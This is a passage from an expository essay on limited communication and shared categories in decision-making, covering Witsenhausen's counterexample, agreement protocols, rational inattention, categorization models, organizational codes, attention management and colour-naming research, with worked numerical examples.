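| Move it to the nearest of ±3.25, ±9.75 and so on | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Later researchers searched by computer and got the cost down to about 0.167, using steps that slope slightly rather than lying flat.

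A doctor might be in this position if she couldn't speak to her colleague but could set an infusion pump that he would read from across a dark room. She should choose from a few widely spaced rates, even if the best rate for the patient lies between two of them.

The example shows that a controller can do badly by choosing an action for its direct effects and ignoring what the next controller will learn from it. A first controller that did this would leave x₀ unchanged, for a loss of 0.96. The example doesn't show that belief and communication can't be separated, though it is sometimes read that way. The first controller knows x₀ exactly, so it has no estimate to distort. The second controller's best guess is always the average value of x₁ given what it sees, which is also the most accurate estimate.

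The two rules also can't be improved safely one at a time. Telsang and colleagues derived a pair of equations for rules that are best replies to each other, and solved them numerically for several settings. Linear rules were best in some settings and nonlinear rules in others. But two rules can be best replies to each other and still perform badly together. In the standard case, neither controller can improve on either of the two tied linear solutions by changing its own rule alone, yet both solutions have a loss of 0.96, almost six times that of the best known rules. A team that alternately perfected its way of interpreting signals and its way of sending them could stay at that loss indefinitely.

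The control theorist John Doyle asked whether the problem is artificial, since engineers could give the controllers a separate communication channel. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, reply that linear rules become optimal only if that channel is perfectly reliable and has unlimited capacity. With any finite channel, signalling through the action can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. Nonlinear rules that ignore the extra channel can even beat linear rules that use it.

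Grover and Sahai also show that the result doesn't depend on the noise being normal. Suppose the noise never exceeds some amount *a*. The first controller can move the number to the nearest of a row of points 2*a* apart, a move of at most *a*. The second controller can then identify that point without error, so the cost is at most *k*²*a*². If the noise is uniform with variance 1, *k* is 0.01 and σ is 100, this bound is 0.0003, while the best linear rules have a cost of 0.9999.

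*A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) extends the problem to a chain of controllers, each of which sees only a noisy version of the number its predecessor left. Nobody has found a formula for the best rules, even with two controllers, so Zhu and Başar require every controller except the last to act linearly. The variance of the number passed along is then a sufficient summary of what happened earlier. If the controllers may signal nonlinearly, the variance is no longer enough, because their successors can exploit the whole shape of the distribution. What an agent needs to track therefore depends on how the others signal.

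With three controllers, Zhu and Başar found three sets of linear rules that no small adjustment could improve. As they changed the initial variance, the best set switched abruptly at two points. A team that adapted its rules gradually to new conditions could easily be left with a set that was no longer the best.

### Agreeing on a bad answer

In the examples so far, someone designed the rules in advance. People without such rules might instead tell each other what they think and revise their views until they agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Later researchers showed that people can come close to agreement in a few exchanges.

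Agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which Alice and Bob see different evidence and exchange messages. Charlie then chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward. In the agreement procedure, Alice and Bob repeatedly announce the action each currently thinks is best.

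In one game, Alice and Bob each draw a number, say from 0 to 99, and Charlie must name the last two digits of the sum. A correct answer pays 1 if it is 00 and 0.99 otherwise. Alice doesn't know Bob's number, so every answer is equally likely from her point of view, and she prefers 00 for the slightly larger prize. Bob reasons the same way. They agree at once and no further announcement will change their minds, but 00 is correct only one time in a hundred. If each had used seven bits to send their number, Charlie would always have been right.

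This is the same failure as in Yüksel's example. Alice and Bob report conclusions, and their evidence doesn't affect those conclusions until someone combines it. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that if a game needs *b* bits for perfect decisions, agents who reach agreement may earn only about 2^(−*b*/2) of the possible reward. This is also roughly the worst case if no reward is negative and the agreement is stable. The guarantee weakens as more agents divide up the evidence.

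Stable agreement can also take a very long time. In another game, Alice and Bob receive numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or one apart, and Charlie must say whether they are equal. Suppose each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. Someone who holds a 1 thinks the numbers are equal with 60% probability, because the other person can hold only 1 or 2. Someone who holds a 40 puts it at 43%, since there are two ways to differ. So both say "different" unless one of them has a number at the end of the range. From agreeing, they learn only that neither number is at an end, which shortens the range by one at each end, and they repeat the process. With 40 and 41, this takes 40 rounds. Each could instead have sent one bit for whether their number was odd or even, because numbers at most one apart are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even.

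Earlier work showed that agreement does lead to good decisions under certain conditions. One condition is that whenever the team's best fixed action falls short, at least one member can use their private evidence to improve on it by some minimum amount. The sum game violates this condition because neither number helps without the other. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that every game that meets the condition has a short, nearly perfect protocol (a set of rules for who sends what). They therefore looked for a way to find good protocols whenever short ones exist.

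### Finding the right questions

Searching through all possible protocols is infeasible even if Alice can send only one bit. Her message divides her possible observations into two groups, and 100 observations can be divided in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Bedaywi and colleagues avoid this search by grouping observations that hardly need to be told apart, a method they call coarsening. A designer who knows how often each pair of observations occurs, and the reward for each action when it does, can do this as follows.

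1. Pool all of Alice's observations and all of Bob's, and give each action its average reward over everything.
2. Look for an action, a set of Alice's observations and a set of Bob's for which these averages are misleading. The test is the size of the error multiplied by how often both observations fall in their sets, and the designer chooses a tolerance ε for it.
3. Turn the two sets into yes-or-no questions. Alice's question is whether her observation is in her set, and Bob's is whether his is in his set. Recalculate the average rewards separately for each pattern of answers.
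4. Repeat the search until it finds no more large errors.
5. When the game is played, Alice and Bob answer all their questions, and Charlie takes the action with the highest average reward for those answers.

Finding the largest error in the second step would be intractable, but a known algorithm quickly finds one at least a fixed fraction as large. The process also has to stop, because each new pair of questions raises the average squared reward in the table by at least a fixed amount, and that average can't exceed 1. The number of questions is therefore at most proportional to 1/ε², however many observations there are.

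According to the first table, "equal" would be right about 43% of the time in the game of equal and neighbouring numbers. But when both numbers are odd, "equal" is always right. If the search selects the odd numbers for both players, the first pair of questions is "Is your number odd?", and no errors remain after that. So the method can find in one round a distinction that the agreement procedure never uses.

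The guarantee for the general case has a short proof. A protocol with *b* bits sorts the pairs of observations into at most 2^*b* blocks and assigns one action to each. Every block combines a set of Alice's observations with a set of Bob's, so the reward calculated from the coarse table is off by at most ε for each block and at most 2^*b* ε for the whole protocol. Charlie's choices have at least as high a calculated reward as any protocol. Their actual reward equals the calculated one, because they depend only on the answers and the table contains the true averages for those answers. So the team falls short of the best *b*-bit protocol by at most 2^*b* ε.

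To come within 0.2 of the best two-bit protocol, ε must be 0.05. Even with the better of the two search algorithms that Bedaywi and colleagues mention, the bound is then 1,276 questions each. By comparison, naming a number from 1 to 100 takes seven bits. The guarantee is therefore helpful only when describing the observations in full would take thousands of bits. The method may need far fewer questions than the bound, as in the game of neighbouring numbers, but the paper contains no experiments showing how often this happens.

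Some of this extra communication is unavoidable if the team wants perfect decisions. Bedaywi and colleagues prove this using map colouring. Alice and Bob each receive the name of a country, and the two countries are either the same or neighbours. Charlie must say which. If the map is coloured so that neighbours always differ, Alice can name her country's colour and Bob can say whether his matches. With four colours, this takes three bits. Any perfect protocol of *b* bits also yields a colouring with at most 2^*b* colours. The full proof replaces maps with networks of any shape, which can be much harder to colour. Finding a colouring is known to be NP-hard even with exponentially more colours than necessary. So unless P = NP, which would give fast algorithms for many problems that seem intractable, no fast method can always find perfect protocols with fewer than about 2^(*b*−2) bits, where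 *b* is the length of the shortest one.

That result concerns the worst case, and the proof depends on Alice's and Bob's observations being correlated. Even so, a team with limited resources has a good reason not to look for the ideal combination of what to notice and what to say. A short protocol may exist that nobody can find in time, so the team may have to accept a longer one or tolerate some mistakes.

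Bedaywi and colleagues suggest that the same principle applies to what an agent stores for its own later use. They have in mind AI agents whose working notes no longer fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. They think such an agent should judge its notes by the decisions they make possible, even if it can't reconstruct the past from them.

For a hospital, this would mean working out in advance which questions the next shift's decisions depend on, and having the doctor record the answers as she works. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses the questions knows the probability of every combination of findings and the value of every treatment. It also covers only a single exchange, in which neither Alice's answers nor Bob's depend on the other's.

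## Economic models of limited attention and shared categories

In the coarsening method, a designer who knows all the probabilities picks the questions that Alice and Bob will answer. Economists more often ask which questions people with limited attention would pick for themselves. The standard model is *rational inattention*, which Christopher Sims developed in papers from 1998 and 2003. A person in this model can learn anything she likes, but every bit of information takes effort, so she learns only what is worth the effort. Sims measured how much she learns by mutual information, the average reduction in her uncertainty.

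### Paying for each bit

Take the doctor deciding about antibiotics, with the same patients and harms as before. Instead of one fixed test, she can now examine the patient in any way and to any depth, at a price of *c* units per bit. If examining is worthwhile at all, her best plan leads her to one of two posteriors. She treats at the higher one, *p*ₜ, and waits at the lower one, *p*ᵥᵥ, where

$$\frac{p_T}{p_W} = 2^{10/c}, \qquad \frac{1-p_T}{1-p_W} = 2^{-5/c}$$

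The 10 and the 5 are the harms from an untreated infection and from needless treatment. With the risky antibiotic, 30 replaces the 5. At a price of 2.5 units per bit, the two drugs lead to different examinations:

| | Ordinary antibiotic | Risky antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of infection when she treats | 76% | 99.98% |
| Probability of infection when she waits | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Information she pays for | 0.34 bits | 0.43 bits |

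All four probabilities are accurate. For example, 76% of the patients she treats with the ordinary drug have an infection. But the harms determine which probabilities she can end up with, even though they play no part in conditionalization. As long as the share of patients who are infected lies between the two posteriors, it affects how often she treats but not how sure she is when she does. If the effort of examining doubles to 5 units per bit, she won't examine a patient for whom the risky drug is the only option, because no examination would be worth it.

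So goals matter before she has formed any belief about the patient. This extends the earlier example of the second test, where she could only accept or decline a test that someone else had designed. If a colleague will make the decision, the formula should use the harms from his decision, and she needs to know which drug he has before she starts examining the patient.

The model is less convincing as a description of how people think. It doesn't explain how the doctor would find the best plan, and because finding that plan is harder than deciding about one patient, the model faces Thorstad's regress. It also assumes that every bit of information takes the same effort to acquire, although a glance at a thermometer takes less effort than an equally informative hour with the patient's old records.

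### A few bins for many experiences

Limits on memory have a similar effect. *Categorical Cognition* (Fryer and Jackson, 2003) models a person who sorts past experiences into a fixed number of categories and predicts each new case from the average of the category that fits it best. In the paper's example, an employer has dealt with 100 workers, 90 of them white and 10 black. Half of each group has high education and half has low education, which makes four types of worker, but the employer can form only three categories.

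If race and education count equally, the best sorting puts highly educated white workers in one category, less educated white workers in another, and all the black workers in the third. The workers' total distance from their category averages is then 5. If the employer merged the less educated workers of both races, the total would be 9, because that category would contain 50 people rather than 10. The general result is that agents with limited memory group rare cases together.

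The employer therefore expects a highly educated black worker to be halfway between high and low, even though the employer can see the worker's qualifications. This reduces what black workers gain from education, so fewer of them may pursue it. Fryer and Jackson argue that discrimination could arise this way without any dislike of black workers, though they accept that an employer who overcame the bias could profit by hiring the people others undervalue.

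Race doesn't predict productivity in this example, so an employer who cared only about productivity could sort everyone perfectly by education, using just two of the three categories. Fryer and Jackson argue that people keep track of race anyway because they use the same categories for many tasks, and race is easy to see and often correlates with other things they want to predict. With only three categories, the employer has to choose which of these tasks to prioritize when storing the experience.

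### Too little data

Even someone with unlimited memory can have good reason to use coarse categories if she has seen few cases. For example, suppose patients take 6 days on average to recover from one illness and 8 from a similar one, with a standard deviation of 4 days in each. A doctor who doesn't know these averages has to estimate them from past patients. She can estimate a separate average for each illness, or treat them as one and estimate a single average.

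| Past cases of each illness | Squared error with two categories | Squared error with one category |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

With one category, she will be wrong by a day about each illness however many patients she sees, an error statisticians call *bias*. Two categories avoid the bias, but a few unusual patients can distort each estimate, which is the problem of *variance*. Mohlin's *Optimal categorization* (2014) shows that, in general, the best category is larger when individual cases vary more at random, and smaller when the true averages differ more or when there are more data.

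Peski, in *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization*, concludes that people's habit of categorizing isn't in itself evidence of bounded rationality. He considers a learner who starts with no reason to think any two objects more alike than any others. In the long run, this learner can sort objects into a few large categories and predict as well as an ideal reasoner. With little data, an ideal reasoner might still do better. For example, if the doctor with four cases of each illness knew that such illnesses usually differ by about two days, she could move each average two thirds of the way towards the joint average, and her error would fall to about 2.7.

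The doctor who merges the illnesses cares only about accuracy, so coarse categories don't show that other goals have influenced her beliefs. Her goals determined only her choice to predict recovery times.

Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, apply the trade-off between bias and variance to people trying to predict each other. In each period, players first learn how an earlier group behaved. They then group similar-seeming situations into categories, each containing a minimum amount of data where possible. In each situation, they expect the average behaviour for its category, and only then choose the best response to that expectation.

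That order does not cleanly separate beliefs from choices, because the data depend on earlier choices. In one of Jehiel and Mohlin's applications, buyers bid for goods of unknown quality, and people learn the quality only of goods that sell. Past bids therefore determine which qualities later buyers can learn about, and so how they categorize goods and what they bid. Bids cycle and never fall below the level that standard theory predicts. Even a buyer who categorizes goods only for accuracy may be using a sample that was selected by people with other goals.

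### Categories that two people can share

A category that suits one person's evidence may be useless to a partner who has different evidence. Zack Davis, who argued on LessWrong against "unnatural" categories, also described a case where a worse boundary is the right one. Objects come in two clusters that differ slightly on 40 features. Someone who sees all 40 can tell the clusters apart almost perfectly, but two partners who must both treat an object the same way see only one feature each. One may see a feature that suggests the first cluster while the other sees one that suggests the second.

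There is also a 41st feature, which has no bearing on any decision. Three quarters of the objects in one cluster have it, as do one quarter of those in the other. If both partners can see this feature, they should name objects by it, even though they will misname a quarter of the objects. Davis calls such groupings "Schelling categories", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out.

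Davis's real-world example is the age of majority. Fitness to vote or sign a contract depends on maturity, which people judge differently and can't easily prove to each other, but everyone can agree on a birthday. People can also agree by deferring to an authority, as shoppers do when they take "Grade AA" to mean whatever eggs the inspectors stamp with that grade. But this gives people a reason to seek the label without the quality it is supposed to indicate. Davis suspects that this is why finance has so many vice presidents.

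One commenter objected that Davis had confused coordination with the effort of observing. The 41st feature is also the most informative single feature, so someone working alone who could observe only one should choose it too. We can see what coordination adds only if the shared cue is less informative than the private ones.

Two doctors must each decide whether a patient has an infection, and half of such patients do. Each doctor's bedside impression is right 80% of the time, and the two doctors' mistakes are independent. The temperature on the chart gives the right answer 75% of the time. Each doctor can keep only one of the two cues in mind. If both rely on their impressions, they are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. If both rely on the chart, they always agree.

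Let *w* be the weight on agreement and 1 − *w* the weight on each doctor's accuracy. Impressions score 0.68*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), and the chart scores *w* + 0.75(1 − *w*). The chart scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.05/0.37, or about 0.135.

| Weight on agreement | Both use impressions | Both use the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.135 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 |

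So a fairly small interest in agreement is enough to make each doctor discard her better evidence. Both doctors are then wrong in the 25% of cases where the chart is wrong.

The conflict comes from the limit on memory. If each doctor can remember both cues, she can use the chart for the plan she shares with her colleague and her impression for her own judgement. The doctors then always agree on the plan, and each doctor's own judgement is right 80% of the time. This scores 0.8 + 0.2*w*, which neither cue alone can beat at any weight. If one answer has to serve both purposes, she must still choose between agreeing and being right, but the choice is now about what to say. She can give the chart's answer while privately believing there is a 57% chance it is wrong, which is the correct probability when her impression disagrees with the chart.

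If the doctors can also tell each other their impressions, they can take a majority vote among the two impressions and the chart. They would then always agree and be right 88% of the time. Davis likewise points out that partners who can share their observations freely don't need the 41st feature.

### Wanting to know what others know

The doctors' choice of cue also depends on what each expects the other to do. A doctor who uses her impression will agree with a colleague who uses the chart in only 65% of cases. If he uses the chart, she should use it too once *w* is above 0.125. If he uses his impression, she should use hers at every weight, because it is more accurate than the chart and agrees with his impression slightly more often than the chart does. So when *w* is above 0.125, the doctors can settle on either cue, and neither will want to change alone. They may stay with their impressions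 even when both would be better off with the chart.

Hellwig and Veldkamp prove in *Knowing What Others Know* (2009) that, in large groups, people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. Differences in belief then become hard to sustain, and there may be several stable patterns of who learns what. The reverse holds when people do better by acting differently from others. For example, a fishing crew that wants to avoid crowded waters should look for information that other crews don't have.

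Hellwig and Veldkamp's model gives a stronger reason for communication to affect belief than any of the theorems about senders and receivers. People in the model choose what to learn with other people's knowledge in mind, and their beliefs converge because they have looked at the same things, even though nobody has to send a message. Each person's beliefs still fit the evidence they have seen.

Coordination can also make categories coarser. *Categorization and Coordination* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2014) starts from the result that someone with few past cases may predict better with broad categories, and shows that wanting to match other people's predictions can be a further reason to use them. Suppose two doctors each see 16 different patients with each of the two illnesses. With two categories, each doctor's squared error is 1.0 and the average squared gap between their estimates is 2.0.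 With one category, the error rises to 1.5 but the gap shrinks to 1.0, because averages of larger samples differ less. A doctor who gives more than a third of the weight to matching her colleague should therefore merge the illnesses, even though this makes her own estimates less accurate.

The published version, Daskalova and Vriend (2020), limits this claim to outcomes that are partly random. Coordination can then favour coarse categories because people's experiences differ by chance. If outcomes were deterministic, so that every patient took exactly 6 or exactly 8 days to recover, the two doctors would reach identical estimates with the finer categories and would gain nothing by merging them.

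### Codes inside firms

Large organizations have to decide how much their departments should share a vocabulary. Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1974 that firms save effort by developing internal codes, and *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2007) models this idea. In an earlier version, *Codes in Organizations* (2005), a salesman learns exactly what a client wants and describes it to an engineer. Both can learn only a limited number of words. Each word covers several possibilities, and the engineer must search through all of them, which takes longer when the word is broad.

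An efficient code has precise words for common events and vague ones for rare events, much like Fryer and Jackson's categories. Linguists have tested related ideas on colour names. Problems arise when departments see different events. For example, two hospital departments might treat the same five conditions and have two words each for them. Anyone who hears a word must check every condition it covers.

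| Condition | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the first department | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of cases in the second department | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The first department does best with one word for A and B and another for C, D and E, averaging 2.3 checks per patient. The second also averages 2.3 with its best code, which has one word for D and E and another for the rest. If they must share a code, the best one has a word for A and E and another for B, C and D. It takes an average of 2.5 checks in both departments, and neither would have chosen it alone. If the first department imposed its own code, it would stay at 2.3 while the second went up to 2.8. Crémer and colleagues find the same advantage for early adopters, whose needs tend to dominate a code that others join later.

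Departments that share a code can help each other by passing on clients. In the model, a department can serve one client at a time but may receive none, one or two. If the chances of receiving none and of receiving two are both 25%, each department serves 0.75 clients on average when they work separately and 0.81 when they can pass clients on. Crémer and colleagues show that a common code becomes more attractive as this gain grows, as the departments' clients become more alike, and as vague messages take less work to sort out. A firm can also keep separate codes and pay a manager to translate, which can be the best arrangement when vague messages take a fair amount of work to sort out, but not so much that the departments should stop cooperating.

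If everyone in the model can learn the same fixed number of words, it is never efficient for a person who deals with two departments to learn a little of each one's dialect. Each word that only one department uses takes the place of a word that could have made both conversations more precise. Crémer and colleagues accept that in practice a manager may learn more words than other people and that departments may keep some terms of their own.

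They illustrate the harm separate codes can do with an accident that Scott Snook describes in a book. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. Orders barred all aircraft from entering the no-fly zone until fighters had checked the zone for enemy radar. Air Force pilots took "aircraft" to include helicopters, but Army pilots didn't. The helicopter crews therefore believed they were obeying the order, and the fighter pilots believed no American helicopter could be there. The two services had also interpreted the rules for electronic identification differently, so the helicopters gave the wrong signal when the fighters checked.

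Microsoft had a less dangerous version of the problem in 1994. Each business unit reported its finances in its own way, and the company had 18 databases of personnel records. Robert Herbold, then chief operating officer, introduced common systems that let managers read any unit's figures directly. The head of the German business objected at first because his own system captured features of the German market that the common one would miss. The change was a success according to Herbold, who had led it.

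The salesman in the model knows exactly what the client wants, whatever code he uses, so a common code makes his messages vaguer without making his beliefs less accurate. Microsoft's databases were different because they were the firm's memory as well as its means of communication, so once the German office recorded a sale only in the common categories, nobody could recover the details.

### Merging two private languages

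In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) ran an experiment with students to measure how well people translate between codes. Each pair of students, or "firm", had the same 16 photographs of offices. In every round, one student acted as manager and described eight of the photographs so that the other could pick them out in the right order. Both earned more money for faster rounds.

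The first round took 249 seconds on average and the twentieth took 48. One pair first described one picture by listing three people, two computers, some charts, the men's ties and the woman's hair, and soon shortened this to "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". One pair named a photograph "Uday Rao" because a man in it looked like a professor who taught them both.

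Weber and Camerer then merged the firms. A manager from one firm described photographs to her old partner and to a newcomer from the other firm at the same time.

| Stage | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| First round with a new partner | 249 seconds |
| Last round before the merger | 48 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds |
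| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 seconds |

Times went up after the merger in all 11 sessions. Five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra listener didn't cause the slowdown. Even the manager's old partner slowed down, to 114 seconds in the first round after the merger, because the manager was now also speaking to someone who didn't know the pair's names for things.

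Before the merger, the students, who knew both firms' past times, predicted that the merged firm would average 69 seconds per round over ten rounds. The actual average was 86 seconds, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too low. The students also tended to blame each other. Newcomers had rated their old partners' ability at 6.7 out of 9 but rated their new managers' ability at 4.8.

This is direct evidence against the claim of separate vocabularies, at least in the short run. Everyone had studied the same 16 photographs for 20 rounds and wanted the same outcome, yet translation still more than doubled the time. But merged firms were much faster than beginners from the start, and after five rounds they were only about nine seconds slower than the original pairs had been.

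It is less clear whether the private names had changed what people saw. One manager kept describing a photograph by the coffee mugs on a table. The newcomer's firm had called the same photograph "cupboard in back", so she asked whether there was a cupboard. There was, but the manager answered, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" Perhaps the manager had stopped noticing the cupboard after many rounds of saying "coffee mugs", or was too annoyed to look. The experiment recorded speed, which can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

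### Listeners who ignore things

Even a speaker with perfect memory and vocabulary may have a listener with limited attention. A well-meaning speaker can then sometimes help by leaving things out. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a sender who wants the receiver to make good decisions but disregards the effort the receiver spends on understanding. The receiver does take that effort into account, and may ignore part of what the sender provides.

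In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same economists give the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. Each statement on the exam is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses the square of his mistake. His effort costs him κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after studying. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that he will pay full attention to a set of messages only if, for each neighbouring pair,

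$$|a' - a| \ge \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert \nu' - \nu \rVert$$

where *a* and *a*′ are the answers he would give after the two messages, and ν and ν′ are the beliefs they would leave him with. In words, telling two messages apart has to change his answer enough to justify the change in his beliefs.

Suppose there are 30 statements, ten of each kind, and κ is 0.6. If the teacher gives the student all the answers, learning that a statement is true rather than uncertain would change the student's answer by 1. This is less than the right-hand side, about 1.10, so the student doesn't learn that distinction. He learns only which way each statement leans, assigns the uncertain ones a direction at random, and answers 2/3 or −2/3 to every statement.

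The teacher can do better by moving one true statement and one false one into the "uncertain" group. The student knows that two of the twelve statements in that group don't belong there, but not which two. The group is now less informative, so learning it changes his beliefs less. The right-hand side falls to 0.96, and he attends fully.

| What the teacher provides | What the student answers | Total loss on the exam | Loss plus effort |
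|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 answers | 2/3 or −2/3 | 6.7 | 10.7 |
| Nine "true", nine "false", twelve "uncertain" | 1, −1 or 0 | 2.0 | 11.9 |

When she withholds two answers, his loss falls by more than two thirds. But he works harder for it, and by his own reckoning he would be better off with the full list. Whether she has helped him depends on whether his effort should count. A doctor's effort probably shouldn't count for much compared with a patient's safety.

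If attention takes more effort, the teacher should exaggerate instead. With κ at 1, she could group the uncertain statements with the true ones. The student would then answer 1/2 to the 20 statements in that group and −1 to the rest, for a loss of 5 instead of 6.7.

Withholding can help in this example only when κ is between 0.5 and 2. Below 0.5 the student learns everything she gives him, and above 2 he learns nothing. There must also be more than one thing to learn. If every statement were simply true or false, the full list would always be best, because hiding part of it couldn't redirect his attention elsewhere. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full information is best in every such problem if and only if there is a single issue. They also mention earlier work by Lester, Persico and Visschers on courts, where a judge who excludes some evidence can lead a jury to examine the rest better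 and make fewer mistakes.

The teacher must also stick to her policy. When she sees the true statement she had planned to call uncertain, she would rather tell the student it is true. If he expects such exceptions, the groups no longer mean what they did, and he will stop paying full attention. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, study a receiver who must make an effort to work out what the sender's message was. They too find that a sender benefits from being able to commit to a policy, even when she and the receiver want the same thing, because otherwise she will exaggerate.

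The teacher's beliefs don't change. She needs to know all 30 answers to decide which two to move, and only the list she hands over is less detailed. So a listener's limits are a reason to choose the message carefully, but not to learn less or believe anything different. This holds as long as she keeps the full list, because a later student may find it easy enough to learn all 30 answers.

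## Studies of how communication shapes categories

If describing a photograph by its coffee mugs for twenty rounds can stop someone from noticing the cupboard, then talking has changed what that person sees as well as what they say. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have looked for similar effects in the categories people use. Some categories may follow the structure of the world or of the human senses. Others may exist because people often need to tell things apart in conversation. People could have separate vocabularies for thinking and talking only if the needs of conversation shaped their words without also shaping the categories they think in.

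### Colour words as compressed messages

Colour is a convenient test because researchers can show the same colours to speakers of any language. Some languages have main colour words only for roughly black, white and red, while English has many more. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) explains this variation by treating a colour word as a compressed message.

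In their model, a speaker sees a colour and forms a slightly blurred impression of it, which consists of probabilities for that colour and similar ones. She chooses a word, and the listener uses it to form probabilities of his own. Ideally his would match hers, and she would need few bits to achieve this. The two aims conflict. The *information bottleneck* principle, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, combines them in one formula:

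$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\,I(W;U)$$

*M* is the speaker's impression, *W* is the word and *U* is the colour. The first term is the *complexity* of the vocabulary, which is the mutual information between impression and word. The second contains its *accuracy*, the mutual information between word and colour. β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy offsets, and the best vocabulary has the lowest *F*. Any accuracy lost in choosing a word equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the speaker's probabilities and the listener's.

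Suppose a language needs names for four equally common shades: dark red, light red, dark blue and light blue. Speakers never confuse red with blue, but whichever shade a speaker thinks she sees, there is a 25% chance that she is actually seeing the other shade of the same colour.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | *F* when β is 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
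| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| "Dark" and "light" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.19 | 0.78 |

The two words "red" and "blue" are best. Four words would double the complexity but add only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because speakers are often wrong about the shade. Four words would be better than two only if β were above about 5.3.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on similar data for English and on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 coloured chips. For each language they found the best-fitting β and measured how far the language fell short of the theoretical limit. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting colour words. The best-fitting values of β averaged 1.03, so accuracy seems to count only slightly more than simplicity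 in these languages.

A small shortfall would mean little if almost any sensible vocabulary came close to the limit. To check this, the researchers shifted each language's naming system around the colour wheel in 39 ways, which moved the boundaries without changing the number of words. The real system came closer to the limit than all 39 shifted versions in 93% of languages, and closer than most of them in the rest.

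The model also accounts for vague boundaries. Agarabi and Dyimini each have six major colour categories, but speakers of Agarabi agree much less than speakers of Dyimini on which chips are blue. This difference resembles the way a new category gradually appears in the model as β rises. Some of the model's predictions fail. For example, it predicts that yellow is the first category to appear, but the simplest vocabularies in the survey have no dominant word for it.

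The researchers used the naming data itself to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, which could make the test circular. To guard against this, they tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate. Assuming instead that people mention all colours equally often raised the average shortfall only to 0.24 bits.

This is good evidence that colour words suit both human eyesight and the needs of listeners, but weaker evidence about thought. In the model, every speaker has the same kind of impression, taken from a standard map of colour perception, before she picks a word. That is the estimate-then-encode procedure, so the model can't test whether perceiving is separate from telling because it already assumes that it is. The naming data show only which word people used for each chip, not whether someone with a single word for green and blue sees the difference as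 clearly as anyone else or tends to forget it.

Research on other objects suggests that people still see differences they don't name. Silvey, Kirby and Smith (2013), in *Communication Leads to the Emergence of Sub-optimal Category Structures*, cite work by Barbara Malt and colleagues in which speakers of different languages grouped objects differently by name but judged their similarity in comparable ways.

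### Grouping things by what to do about them

Practical needs could have shaped private categories long before anyone talked about them. O'Connor (2014) studies this in *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, using a type of signalling game that Gerhard Jäger introduced. The sender and receiver both earn more the closer the receiver's act is to the best act for the state the sender sees. There are fewer signals than states, so the sender has to group some states together.

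The sender does best by giving each state the signal that prompts the nearest act, the same rule a sender with squared error should follow. Jäger showed that when successful strategies spread through a population, the stable outcomes follow this rule and group neighbouring states together. Elliott Wagner later found exceptions, though they seem less likely when there are many states.

O'Connor applies the game to a single animal. The state is something in its surroundings, the act is its behaviour, and the signal is the perceptual experience that connects them. "Distance" in these games describes only payoffs. Two states count as close if the same acts work well in both, however different they are in other ways, so the animal may not group things that are objectively alike.

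Too little or too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heartbeat. Suppose low, normal and high levels are equally common, and a nurse with one bit of memory must decide whom to put on a heart monitor. If she remembers "low" or "not low", the best she can do is monitor everyone, including the third of patients who don't need it. If she remembers "normal" or "abnormal", she makes no mistakes, although "abnormal" groups the two levels that differ most. A colleague who has to correct the problem can't tell from "abnormal" which treatment to give, because low and high levels need opposite treatments.

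O'Connor's conclusion is more moderate than the psychologist Donald Hoffman's claim that perception doesn't track reality at all. Similar situations usually call for similar acts, so a vervet monkey should respond the same way to a leopard 20 feet away and one 21 feet away. Different situations sometimes call for similar acts too, so a monkey that escapes from leopards and human hunters in the same way may have no reason to distinguish them. Human colour vision fits this pattern, since surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look the same colour.

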